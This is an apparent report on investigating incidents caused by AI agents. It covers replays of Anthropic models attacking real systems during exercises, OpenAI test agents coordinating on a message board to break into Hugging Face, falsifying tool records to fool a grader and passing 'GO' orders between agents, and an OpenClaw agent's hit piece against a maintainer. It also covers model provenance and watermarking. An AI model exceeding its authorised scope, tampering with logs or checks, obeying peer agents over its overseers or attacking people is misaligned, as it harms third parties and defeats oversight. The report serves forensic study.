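### When the benign explanation was wrong

Investigators can also accept a benign explanation too readily. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security exercises, after a configuration error left the exercises connected to the internet. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their reasoning the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after further tests, it judged the models' behaviour to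 be misaligned.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had recognised such signs in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

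Anthropic then restarted the transcript at chosen points with edited evidence. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real system led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

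Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method on a different attack by the same model, against the maintainer of a software project. They edited the summary that a long-running agent receives in place of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

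This gap between answers and actions is better evidence of misalignment than harm alone, because it suggests that the model could have known what it was doing. But the size of the gap depends on what the model is asked. For three other models, the gap was clear when the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, but slight or absent when they asked whether the maintainer was real.

The same approach can be adapted to the invoice case. Suppose the company requires a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new account, and the agent requested the $48,000 payment without arranging one. The investigator could make four changes, one at a time:

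| Change | Result that would suggest a mistake | Result that would suggest misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the payment that 9015 is unverified and the money may be lost | The agent arranges the call | The agent often pays anyway |
| Make the call much quicker to arrange | The agent skips it about as often | The agent skips it less often |
| Ask a separate copy whether the payment follows company rules | The copy often answers yes | The copy usually answers no |
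| Let the agent choose which payments an auditor will check | Its choice doesn't depend on whether it made the call | It tends to leave out payments made without a call |

None of these results would be conclusive. A quicker call might also be easier to understand, and so reduce honest mistakes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a change can have such side effects or fail to remove the suspected cause completely. It advises giving more weight to predictions that come true than to those that fail, because a failure often means the experiment was badly designed.

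### Whether behaviour can reveal a motive

The post accepts that no number of such tests can reveal why a model acted, because many motives would produce the same behaviour, and calls this the core problem of model forensics. It also concedes that a model may not have a coherent, human-like motive. One part of its internal processing could drive an action while another represents the same action as wrong.

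Its answer is to use "motive" more modestly, to mean a simple factor that helps explain what the model does across many situations. "Kimi avoids effort" qualifies because it correctly predicted what would happen when there were fewer errors to fix. A single transcript may fit several motives, but they will often predict different behaviour when the difficulty, the supervision or the model's own stake in the outcome changes. This seems reasonable for an investigator who needs to choose a remedy, but less satisfactory for a court that wants to know what the model "intended". Another weakness is that a capable misaligned model might act only where an innocent explanation is available.

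The post suggests checking the method on pairs of models that behave identically for different reasons. In its example, which is much like the invoice case, two agents both send money to "thompsom" instead of a friend called "thompson". One has a hidden instruction to divert the money. The other was doing its job, but the researchers edited its context so that the wrong spelling appeared everywhere. A good investigation should incriminate only the agent with the hidden instruction.

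The evidence so far is discouraging for reading a model's motives from its internal activity. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt and sampling 30 responses. They then asked AI agents to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding errors, so the tools may still help with more complicated ones. For now, an investigator who can run the edited prompt should do that rather than rely on these tools.

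### What can defeat a replay

Randomness is the easiest obstacle to manage. Fixing the random seed may help recreate one run, but it won't show how often the agent behaves that way. Three runs are rarely enough to estimate that frequency. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, an agent edited a wiki without approval in 1 of 3 runs, and then in 12 of 30.

The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that has started acting harmfully may tend to continue. If a replay starts just before the payment, the agent could therefore make the payment more often than it would from a fresh start.

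If the provider has retired or updated the model, the investigator may be testing one that behaves differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. The provider's safeguards can also block the test. In 30 replications, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to the version with the hazard, which prevented the comparison. An investigator who counted those runs as harmless would wrongly rule out the hazard as a cause.

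To rebuild the environment, the investigator needs at least the transcript and a snapshot of the files from before the run. These may not be enough if the agent used live services, since a bank or a supplier's website will not return to its earlier state. A language model can simulate these services by writing plausible replies, as it did in the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute studies. But if the real supplier look-up returned account 9015 and the simulated one returns 2206, the replay has removed the cause of the incident without anyone noticing. The replay should therefore use the saved tool result, rather than a simulated one, whenever the agent repeats a request from the original run.

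A model may also recognise that the replay is artificial. In 89% of runs in a simulated test, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from their main analysis of the incident. A model that thinks nothing is real may act more recklessly than it would in the company's live system, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but were also more likely to suspect such a test, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' conduct had really improved.

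A matched control removes this problem only if the model is equally suspicious of both versions. Small print that orders a secret payment may look like a test, and the agent would then behave unusually well in the version where the investigator expects harm. Using the company's real invoices and saved bank replies should make the replay more convincing. The investigator should also report how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test in each version, because a large difference would make the comparison of harm rates hard to trust.

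## Two AI-run intrusions that looked alike to their victims

When someone else's AI agent breaks into an organisation, the organisation can't replay the incident because it has neither the model nor the transcripts. It therefore depends heavily on the provider, as two intrusions show. In 2025, people used Anthropic's Claude to attack organisations they had chosen. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. In both cases, the victims faced software that moved through their systems at machine speed using stolen credentials. The companies running the models held the records that could be used to tell the two cases apart.

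### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the first campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November, attributing it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the use of stolen credentials.

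A victim could have noticed the stolen logins and the speed of the requests, but not who was directing Claude. Anthropic had the user accounts and the conversations, in which the operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This is evidence that people directed the attack and deceived the model, which makes the cause external manipulation. The attribution to a state is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic's report did not include network addresses or file hashes that they could compare with their own logs.

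But the provider's records were not enough to establish the damage, because Claude sometimes told its operators it had obtained working credentials when it had not, or presented public information as secret. An investigator would need the victims' logs to find out what the group took.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

The 2026 intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI later established that in May, agents in training had started leaving notes for one another in that store. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed some forbidden internet access.

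On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store out. Responders who followed up an alert the next day found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement.

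Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders had not understood how significant the message board was, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. The repairs closed the known security holes but did not address why the agents were communicating. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

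### What Hugging Face believed about its attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion run from end to end by an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research. The company locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later. It did not know which model was involved, but considered that it might be a hosted model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

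Much of this was right, since the intruder was an agent system and it came from a security test. But Hugging Face described an attacker with agents at their disposal, and there was no such person. The models were OpenAI's, running with reduced safeguards for the test.

The agents' conduct did little to show whether the intrusions were attacks or malfunctions. They stole credentials, widened their access and copied private data, as a human intruder would. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things", but a patient spy might behave the same way. Mistaking a malfunction for an attack could also have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, remarks that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model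 would have been an international crisis.

The invoice company would be in a similar position if another firm's malfunctioning agent had found the invoice company's bank key and sent the $48,000 order. The company could correctly conclude that someone or something had used a stolen credential, but its own records might never show whether a thief was responsible.

### Rebuilding the attack from the victim's side

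Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

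Some of Hugging Face's best evidence came from outside its own platform. The agents had taken over a test environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from there. They matched the logged commands with records from their own servers and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted.

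Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. These are only the actions the company could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

The recovered logs also included answers that the agents had submitted to the test. From these and the rest of the reconstruction, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to cheat by stealing the solutions. This would have been harder to infer from its server logs alone, which recorded the data theft but not its purpose.

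### How two inquiries became one

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package store. By then, agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own network. Responders connected the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but they had no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

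The link came from an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store.

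Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its responsibility only by asking for those credentials to be revoked. Each of the three matches could have had another explanation:

| Match | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | Two unrelated intruders had obtained them |
| The hostname of OpenAI's package store | An outsider had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there |
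| The storage account | Several attackers were using it, since its password had leaked online |

Together, the matches made it very likely that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion, but an outsider could still have broken into both. To rule that out, OpenAI needed its records of the test runs, which included the agents' commands and reasoning. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

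The two cases compare as follows:

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the victim | Rapid automated activity; stolen logins | The same, with a hostname and a storage account as leads |
| Who chose the target | People | The agents |
| Provider's records that revealed the origin | User accounts and conversations with Claude | Test runs, transcripts and messages between agents |
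| How the provider found out | It detected suspicious use of Claude | It investigated an alert on its own network, then contacted the victim |
| Cause | External manipulation | Malfunction |

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files.

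They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's account refers to "the agent" in the singular, which is understandable when commands arrive through a shared base. The two reconstructions agree on timing, since message board traffic peaked on 11 July, the busiest day in Hugging Face's count.

The investigators' first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check the coverage, METR drew messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200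 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and, for six more, an agent that had probably written or generated them.

This check also helps test whether an outsider was directing the agents. If outsiders had written many of the messages, more than one of the 100 sampled messages would probably have lacked an author among OpenAI's agents. A sample of that size can't rule out that outsiders wrote up to about 5% of the messages, and a single order might have been enough to direct the agents. But METR also traced the search for Hugging Face credentials back to an agent that had found a restricted dataset on 9 July and asked the others for help. That agent's recorded reasoning doesn't attribute the request to an outside instruction.

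The transcripts showed when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. METR found moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions to test the method, and the estimates were accurate in most cases. The method is less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first.

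OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. METR gives the period it covered as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the transcripts were produced. OpenAI did not ask the investigators to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the company had responded or what the agents did to its network after 13 July.

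OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some drafting and redaction decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

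The team could not question or rerun the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This preserved the weights as evidence, but METR's conclusions about the model are based on what the model had already written and done.

### Transcripts with false records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, agents had falsified some of the tool records by tampering with the software that carries out tool calls. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The true figure is probably higher, because METR's first automated search for deception missed the tampering and a later search specifically for tampering still missed several cases.

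The agents were trying to fool an automated grader. They had already worked out the hidden codes for their tasks, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people. The false records are therefore good evidence that the agents cheated, but poor evidence that they planned to mislead a later investigation.

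The two published accounts differ on how far the tampering went. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The accounts may describe different logs, but neither explains the difference. An investigator shouldn't assume the transcripts are unaltered based on OpenAI's statement.

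The falsification was easier to detect because the agents had to prepare it through steps that appeared in the transcript, and because they discussed it openly in their reasoning. They also tried to erase earlier entries, but apparently failed because the logs they could reach were not the ones OpenAI relied on. Tamper-evident logging would not have kept the false entries out.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator rights the day before over the machines that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important, but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's server logs provide separate evidence of the attack itself, although the agents had broken into some of those servers too.

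### AI systems as forensic analysts

METR's team of three couldn't read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI's safety filters interfered at first, as commercial filters had at Hugging Face, but OpenAI then gave METR access to the model without them. A victim can't count on getting such access in the first hours of an attack.

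The AI analysts made serious errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it sound like routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

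GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the attacking agents ran on it. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Anthropic had a similar conflict in 2025, when it used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation into the misuse of Claude. Hugging Face avoided this problem by choosing an unrelated model, although such a model can still misread a log.

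It is better to have AI analysts trace 100 random messages to their authors than to ask the analysts what happened, because a person can check each match. Totals such as 700 attackers depend on thousands of automated judgements, so they are best read as estimates.

### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

The test instructions limited the agents to the specified flaw. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond that limit. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued because its task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR had AI analysts check between 10 and 30 transcripts on this question and saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task.

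OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described using a leaked credential against a third party as "arguably unauthorized". This makes it unlikely that the agent mistook the real internet for a simulation, the explanation Anthropic at first accepted for its own models' intrusions.

One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a third vetoed this as social engineering. An agent that could object to a misleading e-mail could presumably also see that a break-in was wrong. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

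All this supports a finding of misalignment, and OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. The agents' goal is less certain. Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the test solutions, but METR thinks most were trying to learn how the grader worked. METR's AI analysts reviewed 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60% were mainly looking for information about the grader and about 30% for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these classifications closely. This matters for prevention because better protection for the solutions would not have deterred an agent that was looking for information about the grader.

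### Orders from other agents

The agents also assigned one another work. Of those 100 agents, 25 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them a task or because they were dividing up the work. In a separate random sample of 30, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and gave it six minutes.

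That message would look much like a prompt injection to an investigator who had only the first agent's transcript. The wider records show that another of OpenAI's test agents wrote it. Nobody outside OpenAI's system had interfered, so the incident as a whole was a malfunction, even though some agents had manipulated others.

The orders make it harder to judge individual agents. METR reports a researcher's observation that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. An agent may therefore have taken a peer's order for a legitimate instruction, which would be closer to a mistake than to knowing disobedience. Investigating this possibility was outside METR's scope. Such a mistake would not explain the agents that started the attack without orders, or those that wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried on.

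Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message did not prove who had sent it. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and signed a total of 429 messages, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Investigators therefore had to find the transcript in which an agent wrote an order before deciding who had given it.

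The test conditions also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and scaffolding that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the set-up strongly affected whether the agents broke the rules, even if many of them knew the rules.

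## Open-weight models with no accountable operator

OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face intrusion because it had kept its agents' transcripts. Suppose instead that the $48,000 order came from an agent running on a rented server, using a model its operator had downloaded, and that the operator had given the hosting firm a false name. The invoice company might never learn whether a person told the agent to steal the money or the agent found the company's bank key and used it unprompted.

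A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep every record an investigator needs, including some that the customer of a hosted model never gets, so open weights alone don't cause this problem. *Liberate your OpenClaw* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes running an OpenClaw agent on open models either through a hosting service or entirely on the owner's hardware. A hosting service will usually have an account and a payment on file. A fully local agent may leave no such outside record, because OpenClaw keeps its data on the user's machine and has no central server (*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, 2026).

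| Evidence | Accountable firm running open weights | Unknown person running open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | The firm's own logins and keys | At most, one download among thousands |
| Inference and action logs | Complete, if the firm keeps them | On the person's machine, if anywhere |
| Version history | Dated records of each model, prompt and setting | Whatever the software happened to save |
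| Signed reference for the weights | The publisher's hashes, plus the firm's record of later changes | The publisher's hashes for the original, but none for an altered copy |
| Someone obliged to answer | The firm | Nobody, until someone finds the operator |

### What investigators can still collect

The invoice company still has its own logs, which may show how the key leaked. If an employee left it in a public code repository, an agent could have found it by chance. If someone stole it with an e-mail written for one of the finance clerks, the company was probably targeted deliberately, although an agent could have chosen it.

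The network address in the bank's login record leads to a hosting firm or an internet provider. A hosting firm may have billing details and the addresses the customer logged in from. It may also be able to provide a copy of the disk if the investigator asks before the customer deletes the server. An operator who paid with a stolen card and connected through an anonymising service can keep most of this evidence from identifying them.

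The owner of account 9015 is still a lead, although a malfunctioning agent might have paid a stranger.

The machine the agent ran on would be the most useful evidence. Anything the agent published, such as code, comments or blog posts, also shows when it was active and may help identify the model.

### What an OpenClaw agent leaves on its host

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a Linux virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and copied the disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to identify which files each action had changed.

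| Files | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The user's messages, tool calls and results, any saved reasoning, and changes of model during a session |
| Main settings file and its backups | The chosen model, permissions and message channels, with dated earlier versions |
| SOUL.md and other instruction files | The agent's persona, rules and limits |
| Memory files | What the agent saved each day and what it carried into later sessions |
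| Schedule files | Tasks that the agent ran without a new request, and their results |
| Channel records and message headers | For Telegram, the sender's name, username and account number |
| Runtime logs | Tool calls and errors, in a separate temporary folder |

When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old. An investigator who restarts the agent to see how it behaves may destroy this evidence. Deleted conversations last longer because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index.

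None of these files contains the exact context window, but investigators can rebuild parts of it. When the agent reads or edits a file, the transcript records the contents, so earlier versions of SOUL.md may survive there. If the text changed between two readings and no session contains the edit, a person probably made the change outside the agent. AgentDFIR automates some of this work by tracing each line of an instruction file to the session and tool that wrote it, and showing whether a person's message or a tool's result prompted the edit.

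A seized machine that ran an open-weight model may hold more of the agent's reasoning than a customer of a hosted model could get. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning it receives. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini send only summaries and an encrypted version of the reasoning, but a local model has no provider to withhold the full text. The machine may also contain the weights, which an investigator can hash and compare with the published ones.

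Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of a fast-changing program and left out its memory and network traffic. The operator can also delete the whole folder long before anyone finds the machine.

### Identifying the model from its writing

An investigator without access to the machine that ran the agent may have only the agent's published text. Models differ in their vocabulary, punctuation and layout, and these differences can help identify which model wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families. The classifier identified the right model for 81% of new answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% after the researchers had a language model paraphrase every answer and removed the formatting, punctuation, and opening and closing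 words.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. When the classifier chose between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models that developers had derived from a larger "teacher", the classifier distinguished one from its teacher almost perfectly, but another only 75% of the time.

An accuracy of 81% is too low to identify a model from a single post. The classifier also has to pick one of its eight candidates, even if a ninth model wrote the text. An agent's persona file may change its style, and an operator can switch models between posts. Modarres and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on tightly constrained writing tasks, so a bank order would probably reveal almost nothing about which model wrote it.

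The developer of an open-weight model can also test whether a text came from that model or one derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that relies on late training examples affecting a model more strongly than earlier ones. It looks for a correlation between the text and the order of the training examples. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated text should show none. An outsider who has the weights but not the training order can't run the test.

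### Testing a model's ancestry

If the suspect agent still answers questions, an investigator can test whether its model descends from a known one. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to both models, counts how often their outputs agree, and checks whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than unrelated models do. The comparison with unrelated models is needed because almost any model will give the same answer to some questions, such as the capital of France.

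Unusual mistakes are more informative, just as scholars trace the descent of manuscripts through the variants that copyists passed on. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select multiple-choice questions that the known model answers wrongly, whatever the order of the options. The model must also prefer its wrong answer by a clear margin, and few unrelated models may share it. The tool puts these questions to the suspect and computes a score:

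A = matching answers / (K × C)

K is the number of questions and C is the number of orders in which the tool presents the options. With 40 questions in four orders each, a suspect that gives the known model's answer 152 times out of 160 scores 0.95.

In one demonstration, a further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, while a model from outside its lineage matched on 10. With 40 random questions, the gap narrowed to 32 versus 21. In a test on 770 pairs of models, the tool detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. In a second test, which varied how the models were deployed, it detected 93.5% of related pairs.

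Even with a false-match rate of 1%, an investigator who compares a suspect model with 50 unrelated models has about a 40% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't filter or alter the answers. An anonymous operator could do either, or switch the agent off.

Someone who has the suspect model's weights can compare internal activity instead. This can help with merged models, which combine the weights of several others. *FNF* (2026) reports tracing a merge of three models to its origins.

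### Watermarks and planted fingerprints

A developer can also mark a model before release. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a detector can recognise. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the words, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights, where further training can weaken it.

*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a detection rate of 92% for its watermark, with 1% false positives. For one Llama model, the rate was 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and 17% after 1,500. The best of the older methods fell to 8%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, its detector still recognised 60% of the marked texts from one model and 66% from another, compared with 17% to 39% for two older methods. The two papers used different models and training data, so their figures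 don't show which watermark is better.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's watermark most in the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write, which may be the text under investigation. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a watermarked model to solve mathematics problems and found that the watermark weakened more in its solutions than in general text. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. If a thief fine-tuned a model to write fraudulent invoices, the invoices might lose the watermark while the model's other writing kept it. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a text came from a different model.

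A planted fingerprint is a private response that the developer trains the model to give to a secret prompt. It may last longer than a watermark. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints through fine-tuning on two datasets, and the fingerprints also survived compression. But to check for a fingerprint, an investigator must be able to send the secret prompt to the suspect model. Neither fingerprints nor watermarks can identify a model that nobody marked in advance.

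### What the model's name leaves open

Even if these methods establish that the thief's agent ran on a descendant of a well-known open model, the harm could still have come from the original model, a later alteration or the operator's instructions. Stemma counts an untouched copy, a fine-tuned copy and a copy with new standing instructions as equally "related", so a match doesn't show which of these caused the harm.

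The same model can also behave well in one situation and badly in another. Bau Lab (2026) describes Ash, an OpenClaw agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. Ash destroyed its own e-mail server to protect a secret, but in another case it refused more than 14 variants of a prompt injection.

If investigators recover both the altered weights and the operator's instructions, they can test four versions of the incident by running the altered and unaltered models with the operator's instructions and again with neutral ones. All four versions need the same task, tools and memory, and each needs many runs.

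| When the harm occurs | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| In all four versions, about equally often | The original model, or something in the shared task or memory |
| With the operator's instructions, on either model | The instructions |
| With the altered model, under either set of instructions | The alteration |
| Only with the altered model and the operator's instructions | The two in combination |

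A result suggesting that the alteration caused the harm doesn't show that anyone intended it, since careless fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave. Without the operator's files, an investigator can run only the original model with guessed instructions, which shows what that model could do but not what the thief's copy did.

### How open weights can help an investigation

Open weights also help investigators, because nobody can withdraw every copy of a popular open-weight model. Years later, any investigator with enough computing power can load the same file and run it thousands of times without asking the developer or working around its safety filters. Outsiders can repeat the experiment and use methods that need the weights, such as tracing attention to a passage in an e-mail or searching for a trigger.

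However, the investigator has to know which model file to load. A fingerprint may narrow the search to a family of models, which can include many sizes, compressed versions and private adaptations. The investigator also needs the agent's instructions and memory for a rerun.

Account records may identify the person using a hosted model. There are no such records for an open-weight model run locally, but if police later seize the machine, investigators can study the model's behaviour more thoroughly than they could with a hosted one.

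### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The project requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, but the account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) notes that the change was a minor speed improvement and answered a request labelled as suitable for newcomers.

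The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had researched his past contributions and personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but continued to submit code to other projects.

GitHub's public records establish this sequence. Shambaugh also charted the account's activity, using a method a reader had sent him. The account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point.

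The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator said they had given it little guidance beyond short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They also released its SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an "asshole".

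The only evidence for almost all of this is the operator's own statement. The operator published it on the agent's blog, which shows control of the blog but not that the statement is true. The agent had posted a nearly identical copy of SOUL.md, but the match adds little support because the operator could have written both.

The operator said that the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator did not name the models, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model wrote the attack. If a hosted model did, its provider may have had useful records, but Shambaugh had no way of knowing which company to ask.

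Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. He points out that the agent produced two long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, and that it made no further attacks, which doesn't fit a troll. But the speed shows only that a model wrote the text, and a troll might stop once the story had spread. The odds are also the personal judgement of the attack's target.

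The 75% also covers two explanations. The operator may have written a combative persona, or the agent may have made its own persona more combative over time, since OpenClaw's default file invites it to make changes. The operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down appeared. The files Gruber and Hilgert describe could have helped settle this and other open questions.

| Open question | Where to look | What would help to answer it |
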